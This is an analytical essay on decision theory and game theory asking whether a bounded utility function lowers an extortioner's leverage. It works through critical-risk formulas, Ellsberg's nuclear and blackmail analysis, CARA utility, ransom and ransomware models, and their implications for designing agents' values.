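# Whether a bounded utility function reduces a threatener's leverage or only rescales it

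## What gives a threatener leverage?

In game theory, a threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other does what it asks. How well a threat works depends partly on what the victim cares about, and how much. Economists and philosophers describe this with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Some utility functions are bounded, meaning that the numbers never pass a fixed limit. A bound can limit how bad any outcome is by the agent's own measure, so it seems to offer some protection against extortion. Whether it does depends on what gives a threatener leverage.

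In an example from Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Bob values money linearly, so losing his last $1,000 would hurt him as much as losing his first.

Bob would pay if he were certain that Alice would press the button, since $9,000 is better than nothing, and he would keep his money if he were certain that she was bluffing. At some probability in between, he would be indifferent between paying and refusing. To find that probability, he has to compare the sure loss from paying with the gamble of refusing.

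### Putting numbers on preferences

The standard way to make that comparison is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. Its modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms will prefer the gamble with the highest expected utility.

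Utilities are derived from choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the case of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, we can offer her a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

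Both sets of numbers describe the same traveller and predict the same choices, because utilities of this kind have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant, which is called rescaling, doesn't change any decision. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that no option has an absolute utility without further assumptions, and that one person's units can't be compared with another's. Knowing that Bob stands to lose 10,000 units of utility therefore doesn't tell us how badly off he would be. The size of one gap relative to another is informative, because rescaling preserves it. The step down from Cardiff to Bangkok is a quarter of the step down from Cardiff to Amsterdam on either scale.

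### The critical risk

Bob's situation has three outcomes that matter. Since he values money linearly, the dollars he ends up with can serve as his utilities.

| Outcome | What happens | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| s | Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | 10,000 |
| c | Bob concedes and pays | 9,000 |
| t | Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | 0 |

Let p be the credibility of the threat, meaning the probability, in Bob's judgement, that Alice will punish a refusal. Conceding gives him u(c) for certain. Refusing gives him u(s) with probability 1 − p and u(t) with probability p. He is indifferent when the two are equal:

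u(c) = (1 − p) · u(s) + p · u(t)

Multiplying out and moving the terms in p to one side gives

p · (u(s) − u(t)) = u(s) − u(c)

and dividing gives the credibility at which he is indifferent, his critical risk, written p*:

p* = (u(s) − u(c)) / (u(s) − u(t))

The numerator is what the target loses by conceding, and the denominator is what he loses if he is punished. Both losses are measured from the outcome in which he refuses and isn't punished. For Bob the fraction is 1,000/10,000, or 10%, so he does better to pay if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button.

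The traveller's lottery has the same structure, with Cardiff as s, Bangkok as c and Amsterdam as t. Its critical risk is one in four, the chance of Amsterdam at which she became indifferent. So the critical risk directly measures the victim's preferences, of the kind from which von Neumann and Morgenstern built utility, and does not depend on the choice of units.

The formula lets us measure leverage by the credibility a threatener needs to make a given demand, or by the largest demand she can make with a given credibility. Alice needs a credibility of 10% to demand $1,000, and with a credibility of 30% she can demand up to $3,000. A victim with a low critical risk is easy to extort by either measure.

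Baumann uses a slightly different ratio, the cost of conceding divided by the further loss that punishment would bring. For Bob this is 1,000 over 9,000, or one ninth. The critical risk equals this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If Alice asks for only $10, the ratio is about 0.001 and the critical risk about 0.1%, so Bob might well pay. If she asks for $9,000, the ratio is 9 and the critical risk 90%. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only when the ratio is below 1, which means a critical risk below one half. (His two other rules involve the threatener's own costs, such as Alice's $500.) He leaves open how credibility fits into his framework. The critical risk is at least part of the answer, because it is how likely Bob must think Alice is to carry out her threat before conceding becomes the better choice.

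### Ellsberg on blackmail and nuclear war

The idea predates Baumann's essay and comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and military analyst who gave a series of lectures called "The Art of Coercion" in Boston in March 1959. One of them, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), sets out a table in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg thought most threats were inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. He listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do in the threatener's place, or seem irrational (or, as with Hitler, be irrational).

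All four techniques raise p but leave p* unchanged, because p* depends only on how the victim ranks the outcomes and by how much. Changing the victim's utility function can alter p* without affecting how believable the threatener is.

Tim Harford's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a newspaper column about Ellsberg's lecture, describes a robbery in December 1958 in which an old lady put a glass of colourless liquid in front of a bank teller, with a note calling it acid and demanding cash. A cool-headed teller might have refused, since throwing the acid would have brought her only a longer prison sentence, but this one handed over the money. When the police caught her at a second robbery, they found that the glass held tap water. Harford argues that tellers have little to lose by complying, because the money belongs to the bank. In the terms used here, the numerator of the critical risk p* was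 close to zero, so p* was too, and a very doubtful threat was enough.

The fraction itself appears in Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, which grew out of another lecture in the series. His subject there was the outbreak of nuclear war. Soviet leaders could strike first or wait, and if they waited, the United States might strike them. Ellsberg wrote v11 for the Soviet utility of no all-out war, v21 for that of striking first and v12 for that of being the side struck first. He then asked how likely an American strike would have to seem before the Soviet leaders were indifferent between striking and waiting. The answer, which he named the "critical risk", is

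(v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

For the Soviets, waiting corresponds to refusing a threat, striking first to conceding, and suffering an American first strike to being punished. Nobody is demanding anything in this case, but the arithmetic is the same. Ellsberg wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high so that a false alarm would not lead them to start a war, and a high critical risk is likewise good for the victim of a threat.

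He used it to criticise a proposal to station vulnerable, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles would add a little to the damage the Soviet Union suffered if it struck first, but far more to the damage it suffered if the United States did. This would enlarge the fraction's denominator and lower the critical risk. Submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, would raise the critical risk by making a Soviet first strike less attractive. If striking first became as bad for the Soviet Union as being struck first, the critical risk would reach 100%, and its leaders would wait even if they were sure of an attack.

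### What the formula takes for granted

Ellsberg's blackmail table has four cells, but the formula uses only three. It leaves out the case where the victim complies and the threatener punishes him anyway. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* why a threatener should want to rule out this case: violence coerces only if the victim expects it and can avoid it by giving way. A threatener therefore has less leverage if the victim doubts that complying will spare him. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will press the button even after he pays. Paying is then worth 0.95 × 9,000, or 8,550, and his critical risk rises from 10% to 14.5%.

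In what follows, s is the default outcome, the one Bob would have had if Alice had never spoken. Baumann's second essay on the subject, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, observes that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure, and that people tell them apart by appeal to a rather vague "default option". *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses a similar test, on which a demand is extortion if carrying out the threat would leave the victim worse off than the default. A buyer who walks away leaves the seller at the default, whereas Alice's button would leave Bob $10,000 below it.

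Conceding may cost more than the sum demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that paying shows others that the victim pays, so the victim should also count the later threats this invites. If Bob expects his $1,000 payment to cost him another $1,000 in this way, u(c) falls to 8,000 and his critical risk doubles to 20%. The same essay adds that if Alice can predict Bob, she may never threaten him because he is the sort of person who refuses. He may then be right to refuse even when the simple calculation favours paying. The critical risk determines the best reply to a threat that someone has already made, but not the best policy towards threats.

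Finally, the formula assumes that the victim can put a single number on p. Ellsberg gave a famous reason to doubt this. In an experiment that Moscati and Zappia describe, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, yet some eminent decision theorists stood by them after reflection. The chance that a stranger will carry out a threat is surely more like the chance of drawing black than the chance of drawing red. A victim who dislikes unknown odds may well comply even when refusing is the better choice under the formula. This is a real weakness in the model as a description of people, but it matters less for the effect of a bound, which concerns how p* moves when the utilities change.

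### Floors, ceilings and the puzzle

A utility function has a floor if no outcome's utility is below some fixed number, and a ceiling if no outcome's utility is above some fixed number. It can have one without the other. For example, a person's utility function has a floor but no ceiling if losing everything is the worst thing that could happen to them and each further million is always as welcome as the last. "Bounded" can mean having a floor, a ceiling or both, and the difference matters here because threats involve losses.

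The numerical value of a utility function's bound has no meaning by itself. Rescaling can move a lower bound from 0 to minus a million, but it cannot remove the bound or change the ratio between two outcomes' distances above it.

Bob's fraction illustrates the case for a floor. If Alice threatens something ten times as bad for him as losing his $10,000, the denominator becomes 100,000, and the credibility she needs to extract $1,000 drops from 10% to 1%. If the threat is a hundred times as bad, she needs only 0.1%. If Bob's utility has no floor and there is no limit to the harms Alice can threaten, any credibility above zero can be enough. The thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging relies on the same reasoning. But if Bob's utility has a floor at the utility of losing all his money, and his other utilities stay the same, Alice needs a credibility of at least 10% to get her $1,000, whatever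 harm she threatens.

The trouble is in the words "leave his other utilities alone". A bound limits the size of a loss, but the critical risk is one loss divided by another. Suppose we divide all of Bob's utilities by 10,000, so that s is worth 1, c is worth 0.9 and t is worth 0. Bob can now lose at most one unit from where he stands, but Alice still needs a credibility of exactly 10%, because the utility of the $1,000 she is asking for has shrunk by the same factor. A bound also doesn't prevent her from threatening that whole unit. Its effect on her leverage therefore depends on how it changes the value of what she is asking for, as well as the harm she threatens.

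### Less extracted, or less harm done

An agent's designer, meaning anyone in a position to shape its values, might want to bound the agent's utility function so that threateners extract less, or so that less harm results when a threatener carries out a threat. These two goals can conflict.

Schelling remarks that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, and that its only purpose, apart from sport or revenge, is to influence what somebody does. A threatener like Alice would much rather have the money than press the button, and she destroys something only if Bob refuses to pay and she was not bluffing. Baumann studies threats in *Factors of extortion scenarios* because carrying them out could do enormous damage.

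Suppose Bob estimates Alice's credibility at 20%. His critical risk is 10%, so he pays and loses $1,000. Now suppose his designer makes him mind ruin less by raising the utility of t from 0 to 6,000 and changing nothing else. His critical risk rises to 1,000/4,000, or 25%, so he refuses and Alice extracts nothing. But if Alice is still as likely to carry out the threat, and Bob's estimate is right, he now has a 20% chance of losing everything he owns, and his expected loss rises from $1,000 to $2,000. Refusing is better than paying by his new values but worse by his old ones. The change reduces extraction but increases the expected harm from carrying out the threat, and ruin would still leave him with nothing.

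## When does a bound only change the units?

A bound makes no difference to a threat if the bounded function is a rescaling of the original one over the outcomes the threat involves. Alice's threat involves only s, c and t, so the bound's effect on the utility of any other outcome, such as Bob winning a lottery, does not change whether he pays.

With three outcomes the rule also works in reverse. Call the old utility function u and the bounded one v. Because two points fix a straight line, some positive multiplier and constant always turn u(s) into v(s) and u(t) into v(t). If they also turn u(c) into v(c), the critical risk stays the same. If v(c) is higher than the value they give, paying has become relatively less bad and the critical risk falls. If v(c) is lower, the critical risk rises. So whether a bound protects Bob from Alice depends only on where it puts paying on the scale from ruin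 to being left alone. Several natural ways of bounding a utility function leave paying exactly or very nearly where it was.

### Fitting everything between 0 and 1

The crudest method is to divide every utility by some large number. Dividing Bob's by 10,000 left his critical risk at 10%, and any other positive number k would do the same:

p* = (u(s)/k − u(c)/k) / (u(s)/k − u(t)/k) = (u(s) − u(c)) / (u(s) − u(t))

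The k cancels, and a constant added to every utility disappears too, since each difference subtracts it from itself.

Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent that values no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. Suppose a bully threatens to knock a chocolate ice cream out of the hands of a child with these utilities unless she swaps it for his vanilla. Her critical risk is 3/8. It stays the same if we multiply her utilities by 12 (36/96) or divide them by 8 so that they run from 0 to 1 (0.375/1).

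The margin between two options does change with the units, which can mislead. Ellsberg used such a margin alongside the critical risk, taking the gap in expected utility between waiting and striking as a second index of how reliable deterrence was. To give the gap a size, he had to fix a unit, so he arbitrarily assigned 0 and 100 to two of the outcomes. In Bob's case, at a credibility of 30%, refusing is worth 7,000 to him and paying is worth 9,000, so paying is better by 2,000. Dividing his utilities by 10,000 reduces that margin to 0.2, but Bob is no closer to refusing, because anything that might tip him towards refusing shrinks by the same factor. A side benefit of refusing worth $2,000 would close the gap on either scale, because it is worth 2,000 on the first and 0.2 on the second.

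Dividing a utility function by a constant can fit it within a chosen range only if the function was already bounded. An unbounded function divided by a trillion is still unbounded, so a designer who wants to bound it has to flatten or bend it somewhere. Whether this affects a given threat depends on where the function flattens or bends.

### A bound beyond the threatener's reach

Suppose Bob's utility equals his wealth in dollars down to a floor at $1 million of debt, and is flat below it. Alice's button can still destroy only his $10,000, so his critical risk for a $1,000 demand is 10%, as before. Even a threatener who could put him $500,000 in debt would not reach the floor. Bob would stand to lose $510,000, and his critical risk would be about 0.2% with or without the floor. The floor helps only against losses of more than $1,010,000, where it keeps the critical risk from falling below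 about 0.1%.

A ceiling can be irrelevant even when it is very close. If Bob's utility went flat at $10,001, Alice's threat would work exactly as it did before, because paying and being punished both leave him below the $10,000 he starts with. (A function that bends on its way up to a ceiling is another matter.)

A bound can be very large, and some of the best-known arguments for bounding utility work wherever the bound is set. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility functions, opens with a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee. Given some reasonable assumptions, McGee shows that an agent with unbounded utility can be led into an infinite series of bets that are each favourable alone but together are sure to lose. Any bound blocks the argument, even one so remote that no threatener could bring the agent near it.

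One commenter on the post argued that a bound at some practical level looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about a much larger harm, and that a bound set high enough would be indistinguishable in practice from no bound at all. The author replied that the bound was meant to be very high, above the value of any future the author hopes for, though not wildly above it. For threats, I think the commenter's second point must be right in substance, because a utility function that is unchanged for every outcome a threatener can bring about gives the same critical risk as the original.

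The reach that matters is what the victim believes the threatener can do. If Bob gives some small probability to Alice controlling far more than a button, he has to consider outcomes beyond the bound, and the bound starts to affect his decision. Pascal's mugger relies on beliefs of this kind, but Alice doesn't need them because her button has a known effect.

### Small stakes on a curved function

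Many bounded utility functions curve everywhere, so no section of them is exactly a rescaled linear function. But a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so a threat whose stakes fit within such a piece works almost as it would under a linear utility function.

Anyone who maximises the expected value of a smooth utility function will accept a small enough stake in any bet that is favourable on average, so they are close to risk-neutral when stakes are small. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits Kenneth Arrow with this result and shows that stakes of $1,000 or more often count as small.

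To see how good the approximation is, take the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth in dollars and α is a positive number. Utility climbs towards a ceiling of 1 without ever reaching it, and each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. A larger α makes it level off sooner. There is no floor, since utility falls without limit as debts grow. Economists call the attitude to risk that this function describes constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

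Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), gives an example where α, the coefficient of risk aversion, is 0.000001. An agent with this α is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. The gamble is worth $1,000.50 on average, so the agent gives up only about 50 cents to avoid the risk.

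If Bob has the same function, his three outcomes have these utilities:

| Outcome | Bob's wealth | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| s | $10,000 | 0.009950 |
| c | $9,000 | 0.008960 |
| t | $0 | 0 |

Bob's critical risk is 0.000990/0.009950, or 9.96% when calculated without rounding, compared with 10% under linear utility. The ceiling on Bob's utility leaves Alice's position practically unchanged because the whole threat covers only about 1% of the distance from having nothing to the ceiling, and the curve hardly bends over that 1%.

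The approximation gets worse as the stakes grow. With $1 million under threat and a demand for $100,000, the critical risk on this curve is 6.1%, compared with 10% on a straight line. The function is nearly straight only when α multiplied by the threatened loss is well below 1. This product was 0.01 for the $10,000 threat and is 1 for the $1 million threat.

A designer could choose a larger α, so that the function bends noticeably even over small sums, but Rabin shows how drastic that would be. If diminishing marginal utility leads someone to turn down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, however rich she is, then the 880th dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 1/2,000 as much to her as a dollar she already has. Rabin thinks this is absurd as a description of people, and it probably is, but a designer could still give such a function to a machine.

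People do turn down bets like this one, and Rabin's preferred explanation is loss aversion, meaning that they weigh losses from the status quo more heavily than gains. Loss aversion doesn't help the victim of a threat either, at least in its simplest form. Paying and being punished are both losses, so if Bob counts every lost dollar double, the doubling cancels and he is back at 10%.

### Close to the ceiling

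An agent near its utility ceiling can still be vulnerable to threats. Suppose Bob has grown very rich and has the CARA function with α at 0.000001. Gaining or losing a million dollars would hardly change his utility, but he still can't ignore threats to his money, because paying the threatener would also hardly change it. His extra wealth shrinks both losses of utility by the same factor, so he has as much reason to give in as he did when he was poorer.

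Let w be his present wealth, d the sum the threatener demands and L the loss she threatens. Then

u(s) = 1 − e^(−αw)

u(c) = 1 − e^(−α(w − d)) = 1 − e^(−αw) · e^(αd)

u(t) = 1 − e^(−α(w − L)) = 1 − e^(−αw) · e^(αL)

Subtracting gives the two losses in the critical risk:

u(s) − u(c) = e^(−αw) · (e^(αd) − 1)

u(s) − u(t) = e^(−αw) · (e^(αL) − 1)

Both contain the factor e^(−αw), which is Bob's distance from the ceiling. Dividing one by the other removes it:

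p* = (e^(αd) − 1) / (e^(αL) − 1)

Present wealth has dropped out. The table shows what happens when the threatener demands $100,000 and threatens to destroy $1 million.

| Bob's wealth | Distance from ceiling | Utility lost by paying | Utility lost if punished | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.368 | 0.0387 | 0.632 | 6.1% |
| $5 million | 0.00674 | 0.000709 | 0.0116 | 6.1% |
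| $10 million | 0.0000454 | 0.00000477 | 0.0000780 | 6.1% |

Between the first row and the last, the utility Bob stands to lose shrinks by a factor of about 8,100. The utility of the money he would hand over shrinks by the same factor, so the threat must be just as credible as before to make him give in.

Uncertainty about the rest of Bob's wealth makes no difference either, provided it is independent of the threat. If he owns shares that could double or collapse, the average of e^(−αw) over the possibilities replaces e^(−αw) in both losses and cancels in the same way. Forethought points out that CARA is the only form of risk aversion with this property, and counts it as an advantage because a CARA agent doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. It also means that a victim doesn't become harder to extort as he gets richer.

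On other curves, wealth does affect the critical risk. One example is u(w) = w/(w + 1,000,000), which also has a ceiling of 1. For the same demand and the same threat, the critical risk is 5.3% if Bob has $1 million and 9.2% if he has $10 million. He gains this protection because the curve is straighter at higher wealth, and the small size of the utilities contributes nothing to it. As his wealth grows, the critical risk rises only toward the 10% that a linear function would give him at either level of wealth.

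### Threatening the whole range

Suppose the threatener is certain to bring about the worst outcome on the victim's scale if the victim refuses. With p equal to 1, refusing is worth u(t), and the victim does better with any concession that leaves him above it. Bob would hand over $9,999 to save his last dollar. That dollar is worth 0.0001 if his linear utilities run from 0 to 1 and 100 million if they run from 0 to a trillion, and both are more than the 0 he gets by refusing.

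The same holds when the threat is less than certain. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the default has utility R, and the threat has credibility p, then refusing is worth (1 − p) · R. The victim will therefore accept any concession that lowers his utility by less than p · R. A threatener with a credibility of 30% can extract up to 30% of R, however large R is.

Some utility functions approach a floor without reaching it, so there is no worst outcome to threaten. This helps the victim very little. Any concession leaves him some distance above the floor, and a threatener with enough power can threaten an outcome closer to it. If she is certain to carry out her threat, he still prefers to concede.

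### Does a smaller range mean caring less?

One might object that an agent with one unit of utility to lose must care less than an agent with a trillion, and so must be harder to frighten. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* made a related argument, that an agent approaching its maximum utility would care less and less about each new thing until it was "jaded beyond all caring". If that were right, a jaded victim might ignore threats.

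Utility here represents only how an agent chooses between gambles, but the objection treats it as a measure of how strongly the agent feels. Forethought answers a similar worry, that risk-averse AIs would stop working hard once they had some money. If the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. We can't infer from this how hard the agent would work for the extra dollar in either case.

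The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a traveller to show that two people can rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam in the same order and be indifferent between the same lotteries, even if the cities range from a dream come true to a living hell for one and are all more or less bad for the other. Suppose both have tickets to Cardiff, and someone threatens to send them to Amsterdam unless they settle for Bangkok. Both will give in once the threat is more than 25% credible. The difference in feeling may matter a great deal to a friend who can help only one of them, but neither traveller needs to compare her loss with the other's to decide.

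The objection draws on a real phenomenon. As Forethought notes, people tend to work less hard for a dollar when they are rich, because they value the dollar less but dislike the effort just as much. A bound can weaken a threat in the same way if it shrinks some of the victim's values and leaves others alone, as a cap on one good among several does.

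## When does a bound reduce what can be extracted?

A bound weakens a threat when it reduces the threatened harm more than it reduces the loss from giving in. The simplest case involves two separate goods, such as a forest and money. An arsonist threatens to burn an old forest unless the trust that looks after it pays him. If the trust's utility function caps how much utility it can lose when trees burn, the threatened harm shrinks, but the money is worth as much to the trust as before.

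### The forest and the bank account

Let B be the most utility that harm to the forest can cost the trust, and let K be the value, in the same units, of everything the trust could hand over. If it refuses a threat of credibility p, it expects to lose at most pB. It does better to pay only if the payment costs it less than that, and it can't pay more than K. So the most the arsonist can extract is

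min(K, pB)

meaning whichever of the two is smaller. (This assumes that paying saves the forest, and that losing money doesn't change what the forest is worth to the trust.)

Here is what the formula gives when K is 100 and the trust thinks the arsonist is 50% likely to carry out his threat.

| B | pB | Most he can extract |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
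| 60 | 30 | 30 |

Lowering B from 1,000,000 to 1,000 makes the forest matter a thousand times less but saves the trust nothing, because half of 1,000 is still far more than it has in the bank. The cap reduces the loss only when B is below K/p, which is 200 here. Below that point, the arsonist's takings fall in proportion to B, so a cap of 60 limits the loss to 30.

The threshold K/p is lower for more credible threats. If the arsonist were only 1% credible, the threshold would be 10,000, and a cap of 1,000 would limit the loss to 10. If he were certain to act, the threshold would be 100, the same as K. So a designer who can't predict how credible threats will be has to set the cap below K to be sure of any protection.

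That is a demanding condition, because the cap applies to every way of losing the forest. With B at 60, the trust would let a lightning fire destroy all the trees rather than spend 61 of its 100 units on putting it out. Any cap that keeps an agent from giving up everything to a threat sure to be carried out if refused also keeps it from giving up everything to save the good from an accident. The commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who complained of scope insensitivity was right about caps of this kind, because they work by making the agent insensitive to scale.

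When B is far above K/p, reducing K is more useful. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential victim could accumulate resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. If B is 1,000 and p is 50%, halving B doesn't change the most the trust can lose, but moving half its wealth into forms it can't hand over reduces that amount from 100 to 50. Merely caring less about money wouldn't help. Dividing both B and K by ten only rescales the utility function, and the arsonist would get the same amount of money.

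### Evidence from ransoms

Kidnappers and computer criminals make threats of this form, with money on one side and something else on the other. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate a model that the game theorist Reinhard Selten published in 1976. A kidnapper demands a ransom D, and the hostage's family offers some amount C, which may be less. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage even though he gains nothing by it. The probability that he does so is

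a(1 − C/D)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. An offer of nothing carries a risk of a, and full payment carries none. The hostage's death would cost the family W. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, and if he has released the hostage for a ransom, the family gets its money back. His best demand is the largest one that the family will meet in full:

D = a/(1 + a) · W/(1 − q)

If a is 0.5 and the police never catch anyone, the ransom in Selten's model is a third of W, whereas the limit pB would give half of W. The kidnapper gets less in Selten's model because the family can remove part of the risk by making a partial offer. Both ransoms are proportional to the harm, so capping the harm would reduce them.

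Selten's model, however, sets no limit on what the family can pay, so halving W always halves the ransom. Real families have limited money. If this one could raise only 100, it would pay 100 whether W were 1,000 or 1,000,000, and capping W would reduce the ransom only if the cap were below 300.

Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, provides a real example of a cap on one good. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models an organisation that loses data worth L/b if it refuses to pay, where L measures the damage from permanent data loss and b measures the organisation's backup effort, mainly how often it makes backups. The organisation pays if the ransom is no more than L/b. This is the limit pB with p equal to 1, because refusing means losing the locked files. Doubling the backup effort halves the most the organisation would pay.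 The attacker faces two groups of victims, such as hospitals and universities, and does best by demanding exactly what a member of one of the groups would lose.

Victims seem to behave roughly like this. GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims* covers 481 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and an incident response company. Organisations with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay. Organisations that keep good backups are probably better prepared in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference, but I doubt it explains most of such a large gap.

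*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, which also draws on 481 police-reported attacks, likewise finds that fully recoverable backups sharply reduce payment. But it reports that victims were more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. This fits the model less well, because in the model only the final price matters. The study attributes the pattern to differences in how far negotiations progress, which depends partly on the victim's backups and revenue, so it needn't mean that a higher price makes victims more willing to pay.

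Unlike a cap on utility, backups reduce the damage itself. An organisation that refuses to pay and restores its files has lost little. A trust that refuses because of a cap may still lose the whole forest, since the cap affects only how much the trust minds the loss.

### When the threat and the demand are both about money

Alice threatens Bob's money and demands some of it, so any change to how Bob values dollars can affect both how bad the threatened loss is for him and how bad it is to pay. Whether the change protects him depends on the slope of his utility function, which is how much utility each additional dollar adds.

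The average slope between two outcomes is the difference in utility divided by the difference in dollars. Bob's critical risk can be written with two such slopes:

p* = (dollars demanded / dollars threatened) × (average slope from c to s / average slope from t to s)

The first fraction is the critical risk Bob would have if he valued money linearly, which is 10% when Alice demands $1,000 and threatens a $10,000 loss. His actual critical risk is higher than this fraction exactly when the average slope of his utility function is lower from t to s than from c to s. In other words, the dollars he would lose only if Alice punished him must matter less to him, on average, than the dollars he would pay her.

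We can measure the outcomes by the victim's old utility function instead of money. The same condition then determines whether a new function raises the critical risk, whatever shape the old one had.

Bob's utility now has a floor that Alice can reach. It equals his wealth down to $8,000 and is flat below that, so he is indifferent to all losses beyond his first $2,000.

| | Linear utility | Floor at $8,000 |
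|---|---|---|
| Utility lost by paying $1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Utility lost if punished | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Critical risk of the $1,000 demand | 10% | 50% |
| Largest demand at 30% credibility | $3,000 | $600 |
| Largest demand if punishment is certain | just under $10,000 | just under $2,000 |

The average slope from c to s is still 1, because the $1,000 he would pay lies above the floor. The average slope from t to s has fallen to 0.2, because $10,000 now changes utility by only 2,000 units. The ratio of the slopes is 5, which raises the 10% to 50%.

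This is consistent with the rule that shrinking B and K together does nothing, because that rule holds only if every dollar loses the same proportion of its value. B and K have both fallen from 10,000 to 2,000, since losing all his money now lowers Bob's utility by 2,000 units whether Alice destroys it or he hands it over. But Bob's top $2,000 have kept their full value, and those are the dollars he would hand over to meet a small demand.

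### What the floor costs Bob

Once Bob has less than $8,000, losing the rest doesn't lower his utility, so he has no reason to refuse even a stranger who asks for it without making a threat.

The same indifference weakens Bob's defence against Alice. If she is certain to press the button and demands all $10,000, he loses 2,000 units whether he pays or refuses. Laszka and colleagues assume that organisations pay when they are indifferent, and note that the assumption has no practical effect in their model, where a tie occurs only at one exact price. For Bob, every demand from $2,000 to $10,000 produces a tie when punishment is certain, so if he settled ties by paying, Alice could take all $10,000.

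The obvious repair is to make Bob care about the dollars below the floor, perhaps a hundredth as much as about those above it. That would give him a reason not to give them away, but he would also prefer paying $9,999 to certain ruin, as he did before he had a floor. The floor would still protect him against less certain threats, because Alice couldn't get more than $2,000 unless she were more than about 96% credible.

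Bob's floor also makes him reckless. Suppose he has $9,000 and someone offers him an even chance of winning $1,100 or losing everything. His utility would be 10,100 if he won and 8,000 if he lost. The average is 9,050, which is more than his current 9,000, so he accepts the bet even though it leaves him with only $5,050 on average.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies this problem in accident law, where people may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell shows that such people may take too little care, and below some level of wealth take none at all when they are liable for every accident they cause. They may also engage in dangerous activities they ought to avoid. In his example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might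 build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

They also have less reason to insure themselves. If the man with $30,000 bought full cover, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. Similarly, if Bob faced a 10% risk of a fire that would destroy all his money, fair insurance would cost $1,000, but he would pay at most $200. In Shavell's cases the accident victim bears the loss beyond the limit, whereas Bob bears it himself, but his new utility function gives it no weight.

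### Why protection comes with a taste for gambling

A theorem that John Pratt published in 1964, summarised in *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), explains why protection and recklessness arrive together here. Pratt compared two people's utility functions for money and asked when the first person is at least as averse to risk as the second, whatever the gamble and whatever their wealth. One of his equivalent answers compares the ratio

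(u(y) − u(x)) / (u(w) − u(v))

for any four amounts of money with v < w ≤ x < y. The first person is at least as risk-averse exactly when this ratio is never larger for her than for the second person.

Put t in place of v, c in place of both w and x, and s in place of y. The ratio becomes

(u(s) − u(c)) / (u(c) − u(t))

which is Baumann's ratio, and it rises and falls with the critical risk. It follows that a more risk-averse victim never has a higher critical risk for the same threat. This is why the CARA function gave a lower critical risk than a straight line.

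The converse also holds. If a designer changes how Bob values money so that his critical risk rises for some threats and falls for none, the change must also make Bob less risk-averse. This is because paying is the safe option, refusing is a gamble, and a utility function defined only on money gives Alice's gamble the same value as a casino gamble with the same odds and payoffs.

The victim can avoid this problem by caring about something other than money. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an artificial general intelligence that publicly changes its utility function so that giving in to blackmail has very low utility. This raises the numerator of the critical risk without changing the denominator. If giving in cost Bob an extra 4,000 units on top of his $1,000, his critical risk would be 5,000/10,000, or 50%, the same as with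 the floor. He would still care about his last dollar and turn down the reckless bet.

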